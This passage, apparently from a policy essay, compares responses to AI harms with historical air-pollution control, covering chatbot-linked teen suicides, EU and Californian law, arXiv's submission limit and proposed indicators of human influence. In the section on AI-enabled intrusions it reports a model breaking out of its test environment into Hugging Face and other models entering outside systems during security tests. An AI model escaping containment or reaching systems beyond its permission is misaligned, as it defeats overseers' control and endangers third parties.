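Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old boy in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google that October. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead, and in January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle it along with several other families' cases. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025.

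Companies and legislators responded quickly. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and Character.AI stopped offering open-ended conversations to under-18s that November. California's governor signed a law on companion chatbots in October 2025, a year after Garcia sued. The law requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If operators know a user is a child, they must also remind the child at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

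Deaths prompted the California law, as they did the Beaver report on London's smog, but both also address ordinary exposure. The law's reminders to take a break, for example, are aimed at long hours of use. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, which will create a statistic that did not exist before.

The reminders are less certain to work. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that telling British adults they were talking to AI made them barely any harder to persuade, though children may react differently. The law also does much less for adults who gradually come to depend on a chatbot. It will be hard to show that the law has prevented deaths, because suicide has many causes and only a small share of cases involve a chatbot.

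### AI-enabled intrusions

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported on the Delphi study, which covered 24 risks, many of them slow. Near the start, the article mentioned a sudden incident from July 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face.

Over the next two months, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had entered outside systems during security tests. On 29 September, about ten weeks after the Hugging Face breach, AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump. According to Reuters, six of the companies have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December.

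That is fast compared with the air pollution cases, but it is not yet societal correction, because the commitments are voluntary and attacks by people using AI have since increased. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, nearly eight times the daily rate in spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month. AI was not involved in all of the breaches.

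The Japanese figures exist because organisations have to report serious breaches, so officials can see an increase within weeks. No newspaper or school has to report that its readers or pupils have become slightly worse informed. Intrusions are also comparatively easy to prevent. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in November that good security practice would stop nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen. As with famine and chronic hunger, the more visible problem is also the easier one to fix, so it is hard to tell whether visibility or ease explains the quick response.

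### arXiv's limit on papers

Thin scientific papers are a diffuse harm, since each one wastes only a little of many readers' time. But arXiv controls what appears on its server and can change its rules without waiting for a legislature. Its moderators had been seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope", so on 1 October 2026 it limited each submitter to two papers a month, describing the limit as a stopgap in response to AI.

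Submissions rose anyway, from 40,363 in September to 42,152 in October. They had roughly doubled in two years, growing about 2.9% a month. At that rate, October might have brought about 41,500 without a limit, slightly fewer than the actual total.

This doesn't prove that the limit failed, because October is usually a busy month for arXiv and submissions might have risen further without the limit. The limit may also affect few people, since most scientists never post three papers in a month and a prolific group can take turns submitting. The total also doesn't show whether the share of thin papers has fallen, which matters more. A limit on numbers could even remove good papers by productive researchers while letting through one bad paper each from thousands of others.

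arXiv acted on a slow decline in quality without waiting for a scandal or a death. It could because it had its own monthly figures, its moderators had to do the extra work, and it didn't need anyone else's agreement.

### Rules on information quality

No single organisation is in charge of the quality of a society's information. The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closest to a law against a decline in that quality. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* lists the four kinds of "systemic risk" that these companies must assess and reduce: the spread of illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to civic discourse and elections, and harm to children and public well-being.

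Under the EU's Digital Services Act, large online platforms assess their own risks every year, and outside auditors check whether they have complied. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. But the law doesn't specify how much damage to civic discourse is too much. An American regulator can show that a county's air contains 11 micrograms of PM2.5 per cubic metre when the limit is 9, whereas the Commission has to argue about whether a platform's precautions were reasonable. Critics cited in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* fear that political pressure and negotiation with the platforms will therefore decide what the law means.

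The Commission has found it easier to act on specific failures. In December 2025 it issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, for misleading blue ticks and for withholding advertising records and data from the public and researchers. It opened a case against TikTok over election risks in December 2024, eleven days after Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election. So the Commission may enforce even a duty that covers slow harm to public debate mainly after a sudden event.

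The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" more narrowly, for risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* objects that large-scale errors or manipulation can also come from less advanced models. The threshold measures computation rather than harm, and a cheap model that every newsroom uses could do more damage to information than an advanced one that few people use.

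A 2025 code of practice that developers can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act names four systemic risks. Three are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The fourth, "harmful manipulation", concerns strategic attempts to distort what large numbers of people believe or do, which fits a propaganda campaign much better than a decline that nobody intended. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their turnover. The Commission published draft rules for investigating developers in March, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

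Other rules address parts of the problem. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, but the labels don't show whether the content is true. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology listed harm to "information integrity" among the risks of generative AI in 2024, but its guidance is voluntary. In May 2026 a Munich court held Google liable for false claims in its AI summaries, according to PPC Land. People and companies defamed by a summary may therefore have a remedy, but the many readers who each become slightly less well informed have no comparable claim.

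### Rules on human influence

European law protects people's influence over individual decisions better than their influence over institutions. Since 2018, Europeans have had a right not to be subject to important decisions made entirely by computer, with some exceptions. In December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. The ruling partly addresses Smuha's worry about officials who pass on a machine's advice. People can complain to a regulator or go to court, but they first have to know that a computer made the decision.

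The AI Act will also require that a competent person can oversee and overrule AI systems in high-risk uses, such as deciding on welfare benefits or job applications. EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone these duties to 2027, PPC Land reports. Even then, officials might rarely use their power to overrule a system. A regulator would learn more from how often officials disagree with the system, and how often they turn out to be right, than from whether they have that power.

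The Council of Europe's treaty on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, comes closer to covering both slow harms. It commits governments to protecting people's access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. But it has no court or fines of its own, and relies on each government to apply its own laws and report to the other members.

None of these rules preserves the leverage people have because economies and states need their work. A government could obey all of them and still become able to ignore a general strike.

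### The surge of attention in September 2026

The Digital Services Act is evidence that laws on diffuse harms can pass without a disaster. It was prompted by years of scandals about social media rather than a mass-casualty event, and came into force in November 2022, two weeks before the release of ChatGPT.

In a more recent counterexample, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Nobody had died in an AI disaster, so a warning from one well-placed person seems to have had some of the effect people expect from a warning shot.

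But the intrusions had been in the news since July, and without them the resignation might have attracted much less attention. Similarly, Beijing's air monitor might have had less effect without the smog of January 2013.

The surge also didn't change every opinion. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 53% of people expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. YouGov, also polling in September, found concern rising quickly. Both results could be accurate, because someone can start to take the risk of extinction seriously without changing their mind about the chatbot they use at work.

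Much of the new attention went to sudden or extreme dangers. Coxon had warned of extinction, and the companies' commitments to the White House concern safety teams, audits and internal controls. These commitments could help with slow harms if auditors looked for such harms, but an auditor who looks for security failures won't discover that public debate has become less accurate.

In the November election, candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale. Job loss is slow, diffuse and hard to attribute, so its presence in the campaign is good evidence that such a harm can reach the political agenda without a disaster. It may have become a political issue more easily than information quality because governments publish job statistics and most voters can imagine losing their own job. Still, AI didn't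 seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, according to Transformer, a publication about AI policy.

Public demand for human control may not help much against gradual disempowerment. Legislators can satisfy it by requiring AI systems to have an off switch. Even if the switch worked, the economy could come to depend so heavily on AI that nobody would dare to turn it off.

### How much six cases can show

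Suppose that four of these six harms had drawn a strong response, and that the two without one were the decline of information quality and the loss of human influence. Even if diffuseness made no difference, there would be a 1 in 15 chance of those two being the ones left out. The actual record is less clear-cut, because the American response to intrusions is so far voluntary, while the EU has a binding law on civic discourse.

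The harms also differ in many ways other than diffuseness. A town can refuse a building permit much more easily than a country can change how its newsrooms work. Children attract more sympathy than adults. The responses came from different groups, including American voters, European legislators and a scientific archive, which would probably act at different speeds even on the same problem.

The strongest alternative explanation for why governments have done little about information quality is that nobody has shown it is falling. A government's inaction looks the same whether it is sensibly waiting for evidence of a decline or repeating the mistake of those who waited for proof that lead was harmful.

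Four years have passed since ChatGPT's release. In December 1956, four years after the London smog, Britain's Clean Air Act was five months old and had hardly begun to reduce household smoke. The Act went on to achieve more than those first months suggested, and some of the AI laws from 2025 and 2026 may do the same. But Parliament had by then agreed that it wanted less smoke and had given councils a way to reduce it, whereas governments have yet to agree on what to measure for information quality and human influence.

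## Where the comparison with air pollution holds and where it fails

Most places that cleaned up their air eventually had a trusted measure of the pollution, evidence linking the dose to the harm, an affordable substitute, an organised group that wanted change and an authority able to impose it. Few had all five at the start. Los Angeles set up its smog authority before anyone knew what the smog was made of, and EPA ordered refiners to cut lead six years before Needleman published his study of children's teeth. A missing condition therefore slows correction but does not rule it out.

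These are judgements about how far each condition exists for the two slow AI harms:

| Condition | Gradual disempowerment | Epistemic erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted measure | No; only partial indicators | Partly; audits cover what chatbots say, not what people believe |
| Known link from dose to harm | No | Partly; short experiments only |
| Affordable substitute | Mostly no | Often |
| Organised constituency | Partly; unions defend jobs | Partly; publishers and broadcasters defend their own work |
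| Authority able to act | Yes for now, but only within its borders | Partly; the EU can act against large platforms |

The organised groups want to protect their own interests, which is a narrower aim than correcting the harm. A union may accept automation in return for good redundancy pay, and a publisher may stop complaining about AI once it has a licensing deal.

A government can tax or license AI companies, but it may fear losing business to countries that don't. Regulating information raises a different problem, because few people in a democracy would want a ministry to decide what is true, even though hardly anyone objects in principle to an agency that sets limits on soot.

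### Separating the harm from the benefit

Coal was useful too, but people wanted its warmth and not its smoke, so gas could replace it. Epistemic erosion is often unwanted in the same way, because people who ask a chatbot a question want a correct answer.

People's loss of influence is much harder to separate from the benefits of AI than air pollution is from the benefits of industry. A company that replaces its accountants with AI saves money because it no longer needs them, which is also why they can no longer threaten to strike.

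Solar power is now cheaper than coal, but the 2023 essay *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* doubts that safe AI will ever be cheaper than unsafe AI. This seems too pessimistic about accuracy, which customers will pay for, but about right for human influence, which they mostly won't. The essay also expects AI safety to cost a trivial amount compared with rebuilding the world's energy supply. That may be true of making chatbots more accurate, but *Gradual disempowerment* warns that limiting AI's role often means giving up something valuable, and that the more companies have to give up, the more reason they have to get around the limits.

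Parikh and colleagues add that AI use may help at moderate levels and harm at extremes. If *h* hours of use a day improved a person's well-being by 6*h* points and reduced it by *h*² points, the net effect would be:

6*h* − *h*²

That is a gain of 9 points at three hours, nothing at six, and a loss beyond that. A study comparing non-users with six-hour users would find no effect. If a rule cut everyone's use by three hours, six-hour users would gain 9 points and three-hour users would lose 9. Fine particles are simpler to regulate because nobody benefits from breathing them.

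### No unit for influence

A PM2.5 monitor measures the weight of fine particles in a cubic metre of air. Weight is a crude guide to harm, since a microgram of sea salt counts the same as a microgram of soot, but people who disagree about regulation can still agree on the reading.

One proposed mathematical measure of influence, *empowerment*, is the most information that a person's choices can carry about what happens next. Someone who can reliably enter any of four rooms has an empowerment of log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If an AI assistant takes control of the doors and picks the room for them, their empowerment falls to zero. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) points out that some other measures would not change, because they depend only on which rooms the person could end up in.

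But empowerment doesn't account for what people care about. A caller who can choose between four hold tunes has 2 bits of empowerment, the same as a voter who could single-handedly choose between four governments. For this reason, *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) finds that empowerment can't measure how much a person has lost by their own standards. It also criticises POWER, an alternative that averages how well a person could do across many possible goals. Somebody has to decide how much weight each goal gets, and a person who receives rewards whatever they do will score highly while controlling nothing. The citizens in the earlier example, who lived well on redistributed AI income, might score very highly on POWER.

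Better mathematics would not settle whose influence matters or over which decisions, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats as partly a moral judgement.

Epistemic quality is easier to measure, because many questions have settled answers. A statistics office could ask a random sample of people the same fifty factual questions every year and publish the average score. People would argue about which fifty to ask, and a test of settled facts would be a poor measure of how well people judge questions experts disagree on. The score would still be more informative than anything governments publish now.

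### Recovery after the cause stops

Air recovers quickly. St Louis had far clearer skies in the first winter after its smoke law, although people whose lungs were already damaged did not recover as fast.

A profession can take much longer to recover. In a hypothetical country with 40,000 auditors who each work for 40 years, 1,000 retire and 1,000 start every year. If nobody trains for ten years because AI seems about to take over the work, 30,000 will be left. Going back to the old rate of training won't raise that number for another 30 years, because the recruits will only replace people who retire. Training twice as many would close the gap in ten years, if enough experienced auditors remained to teach them.

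Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of loss to start early, since firms and students have less reason to invest in a skill once they think AI will soon replace it. Many lost skills won't be missed, just as few people regret that clerks no longer add columns by hand. But the loss matters if people need the skill to check what AI does or to take over when it fails.

### The ability to respond

London's smog did not make newspapers less reliable or Parliament less dependent on voters. Lead is a partial exception because it slightly lowered the intelligence of the people who had to decide how to respond to it, though the United States still phased it out.

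Gradual disempowerment would weaken the response much more directly, by taking away institutions' reasons to listen. Epistemic erosion would make it harder to discover that anything was wrong, since people would have to judge the quality of their information using that same information. *Memetic Capture* (2026) links the two harms by arguing that culture is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state, so damage to culture spreads to both. Its claim that social media algorithms have already shifted election outcomes is stronger than the evidence. In experiments during the 2020 US election, replacing the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones for three months hardly changed users' political attitudes.

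### Faster harm and faster correction

Researchers had time to study smoke because its effects changed slowly. Hanlon found that a foggy day raised deaths by a similar percentage throughout the century, so an estimate from 1890 would still have been useful in 1950. AI products change within months, so an estimate of how an hour with a chatbot affects people may be out of date before anyone publishes it. Jedlička criticises theories of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI will keep advancing without interruption. A pause in AI progress would give researchers time to catch up, but it would be unwise to rely on one.

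Software is also quicker to correct. British households had to convert their fireplaces one at a time, but an AI company can change an assistant for all its users with one update. A few companies supply most of the models people use, so a regulator would have few firms to inspect, although so few firms can easily lobby together. But one update can also make things worse for millions of people, and a developer can't recall an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer.

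Another advantage is that digital activity leaves records. Hanlon had to infer London's smoke levels from notes about fog, whereas *Who's in Charge?* could apply a newly invented scale to old conversations that users had rated. It found that the share of these conversations in which users showed signs of moderate vulnerability had risen markedly, to about 4% by November 2025. Such logs are more useful for studying epistemic erosion than disempowerment, because a chat doesn't show whether a ministry still listens to its citizens, though the ministry's own records could show how often its officials overrule AI.

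### Impact assessments and a monitoring agency

Before European authorities approve a large project such as a motorway, they must have its environmental effects assessed and let the public comment. Smuha wants a similar procedure for AI. A public body that planned to use AI in its decisions would have to publish an assessment of the effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and anyone could comment. If the body skipped the assessment, people could challenge it in court without showing that they had suffered harm. A monitoring agency, modelled on the European Environment Agency, would publish independent information about AI's long-term effects on society.

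Smuha's proposal would work best for systems like the identity check that left Bill Baine without unemployment benefits. Campaigners could have asked in advance how often the software rejected genuine claimants and how those people would get their money.

The EU has since adopted part of this. Under the AI Act, many public bodies will have to assess how high-risk AI would affect fundamental rights before they use it, and anyone can complain to a regulator about a suspected breach. But the Act doesn't require public comment on the assessments or create an equivalent of the environment agency.

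The main objection is that separate assessments can miss a harm that many systems cause together. Smuha criticised the European Commission's draft of the AI Act for judging systems in isolation, but a welfare office that assessed only its own software could miss the same kind of harm. The monitoring agency is meant to catch such harms, so it may be the most important part of the proposal.

The agency would also need to know what to look for. Tan, a researcher on AI governance, argues that Smuha doesn't clearly distinguish harm to society from the total harm to a group of individuals, and suggests looking at relationships. For example, two neighbours who see different news may stop trusting each other, even if neither has suffered an injury that a court would recognise. Surveys already measure trust, so the agency could start with those.

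*Collective Societal Risks* (2026), an analysis by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), finds that EU law still deals poorly with harm that many lawful products cause together. It notes that regulators assess medicines, food additives and financial products in advance without preventing innovation. Medicines are an imperfect precedent, though, because a drug company can run a trial with a control group and a defined outcome. The Board recommends that the EU first recognise these collective risks explicitly in its AI governance. It also wants stronger enforcement of existing laws, including better access to data, but doesn't call for new ones.

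### Adding up exposure

In *The silent accumulation*, Šucha (2026) proposes assessing people's total exposure to AI, based on how often and how long they use AI systems, how strongly those systems shape their thinking, how many they use and at what age. The effects of several systems might add up, amplify one another or stay negligible until the total passed a threshold. If ten products each contributed one unit of exposure and harm began above eight units, a regulator who assessed each product alone would approve all ten.

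American air law limits the concentration of a pollutant in the air, whatever its source, and makes states decide who has to cut back. Šucha proposes that developers consider which other AI systems their users already have, and whether a new product could push people past a critical level. But a chatbot company doesn't know how long its users spend on video apps, and nobody knows whether there is a critical level or where it would be. There is also no common unit for adding an hour with a navigation app to an hour with an AI companion.

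The idea is more practical in a school, which can list the AI tools its pupils use for reading, writing and mathematics and check whether the pupils still get enough practice without them.

Better population-wide data would show whether cumulative exposure to AI deserves stricter rules. Parikh and colleagues want health surveys to ask about AI routinely, as they do about diet and exercise, and would check the answers against phone records because people misjudge their own use. They would also create registries of AI exposure, like the networks that track the side effects of medicines. Šucha would add tests of attention and questions about social connection to existing surveys such as PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds.

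These surveys could detect small effects. Researchers need about 6,300 people in each of two equal groups to have an 80% chance of finding a difference of a twentieth of a standard deviation, and PISA tested about 690,000 pupils in 2022. In the best case, repeated surveys would reveal a decline years before it caused a scandal.

The main objection is that a difference is much easier to find with a survey than to explain. Some pupils may use AI more because they struggle to concentrate, and pupils who avoid AI still live among people who use it. Šucha accepts that much of the existing evidence on attention and well-being is correlational and shows small effects. The strongest evidence concerns delegated decisions, such as the link between GPS use and poorer spatial memory.

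Šucha also suggests simulating a population so that governments don't have to wait decades for results. But a simulation can only work out the consequences of the link between exposure and harm that its designers assume, and nobody knows what that link is. A better feature of the plan is the three-year pilot it begins with. If the pilot found no association, the case for stricter rules would weaken, whereas few proposals for regulating AI specify a result that would count against them.

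### Indicators of human influence

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control might shrink in steps too subtle to notice until people had already given up their authority. It calls for a clear definition of disempowerment and for long-term data that could reveal the trend in time. Kulveit and colleagues suggest civilian indicators, including AI's share of national income, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, how much popular culture humans still create and how complex new laws are.

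The best-known indicator is the share of income that goes to workers. According to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*, the US share fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Fortune (2026) noted the record low in an article on predictions by the Treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve chairman that AI would soon make America richer.

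That doesn't show that AI is responsible. GDN Online points out that the share has been falling for decades, partly because of weaker unions and globalisation. The trend can also depend on the data. Kulveit and colleagues, using another source, describe the US share as remarkably stable at around 60% for over a century.

Many proposed indicators also measure how much people use AI, which is a poor guide to how much influence they have lost. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* notes that people who let AI write all their code may simply be getting more done. It suggests testing human supervisors by sending them decisions they ought to reject and seeing whether they do. If welfare officials caught 90 of 100 planted errors one year and 40 a few years later, their oversight would clearly be failing, even if the law still gave them the final say.

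This is probably the most useful of these indicators, because it is cheap and measures control directly. One objection, raised in a reply to the essay, is that planted errors would mostly reveal the failures testers expect. They could miss officials who notice a real error but don't act for fear of being held liable.

Combining many indicators into one number would attract more attention. In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues propose an index of how power is shifting between AI companies, governments, the public and others. They hope it will influence policy as the Human Development Index did when it helped turn attention from economic growth towards people's lives. Their index is still a concept, and they acknowledge that a single number can oversimplify power.

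Missing data can also distort an index. *AI amplified democratic backsliding* describes a country index that uses only the indicators available for each country. So a country with risk scores of 2, 2 and 8 would average 4. If its government stopped publishing the worst figure, the average would fall to 2. Governments that no longer needed their citizens would have little reason to keep publishing such figures.

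### Preparing policies before a crisis

When smoke darkened St Louis in the daytime in 1939, Raymond Tucker already knew which coal he wanted to ban. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* recommends similar preparation for AI. It credits many of the well-designed details in the Inflation Reduction Act, America's 2022 climate law, to organisations that had spent years developing policies and getting to know politicians. Preparation can help produce a law, but it doesn't ensure that the law will last. Congress repealed much of the act's support for clean energy in 2025.

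A prepared plan could also keep governments from treating only the symptoms. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) imagines a future in which governments repeatedly rush emergency relief to industries near collapse while people's role in the economy keeps shrinking. The scenario is speculative, but Macmillan responded quickly to the floods of 1953 and slowly to the smog, which shows that the pattern is realistic.

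Gradual disempowerment may never cause a crisis, so a plan that waits for one might never be used. *Position* therefore recommends that governments pass its token tax now, while they still depend on their citizens. In the best case, the tax would give people a secure income before they lost the power to demand one.

But a token tax would also give the state an income that doesn't depend on its citizens' work, which is the weakness *Position* warns about in rentier states. Paying the money directly to citizens would help only if politicians couldn't take it back. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but since 2016 its politicians have usually paid less than the traditional formula gives. Competition between countries is a further obstacle. Kulveit and colleagues fear that if only some countries limit AI, the most powerful economies may be those whose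 people have the least influence, and they expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps.

Legislatures could also pass laws that take effect automatically when a published figure passes a set threshold. The United States already does this on a small scale, extending unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment rate is high enough. Nobody has to prove why the jobs disappeared, which would be especially useful if AI were one of several causes. A similar law for epistemic erosion would need an official measure of what people know, and no government publishes one.
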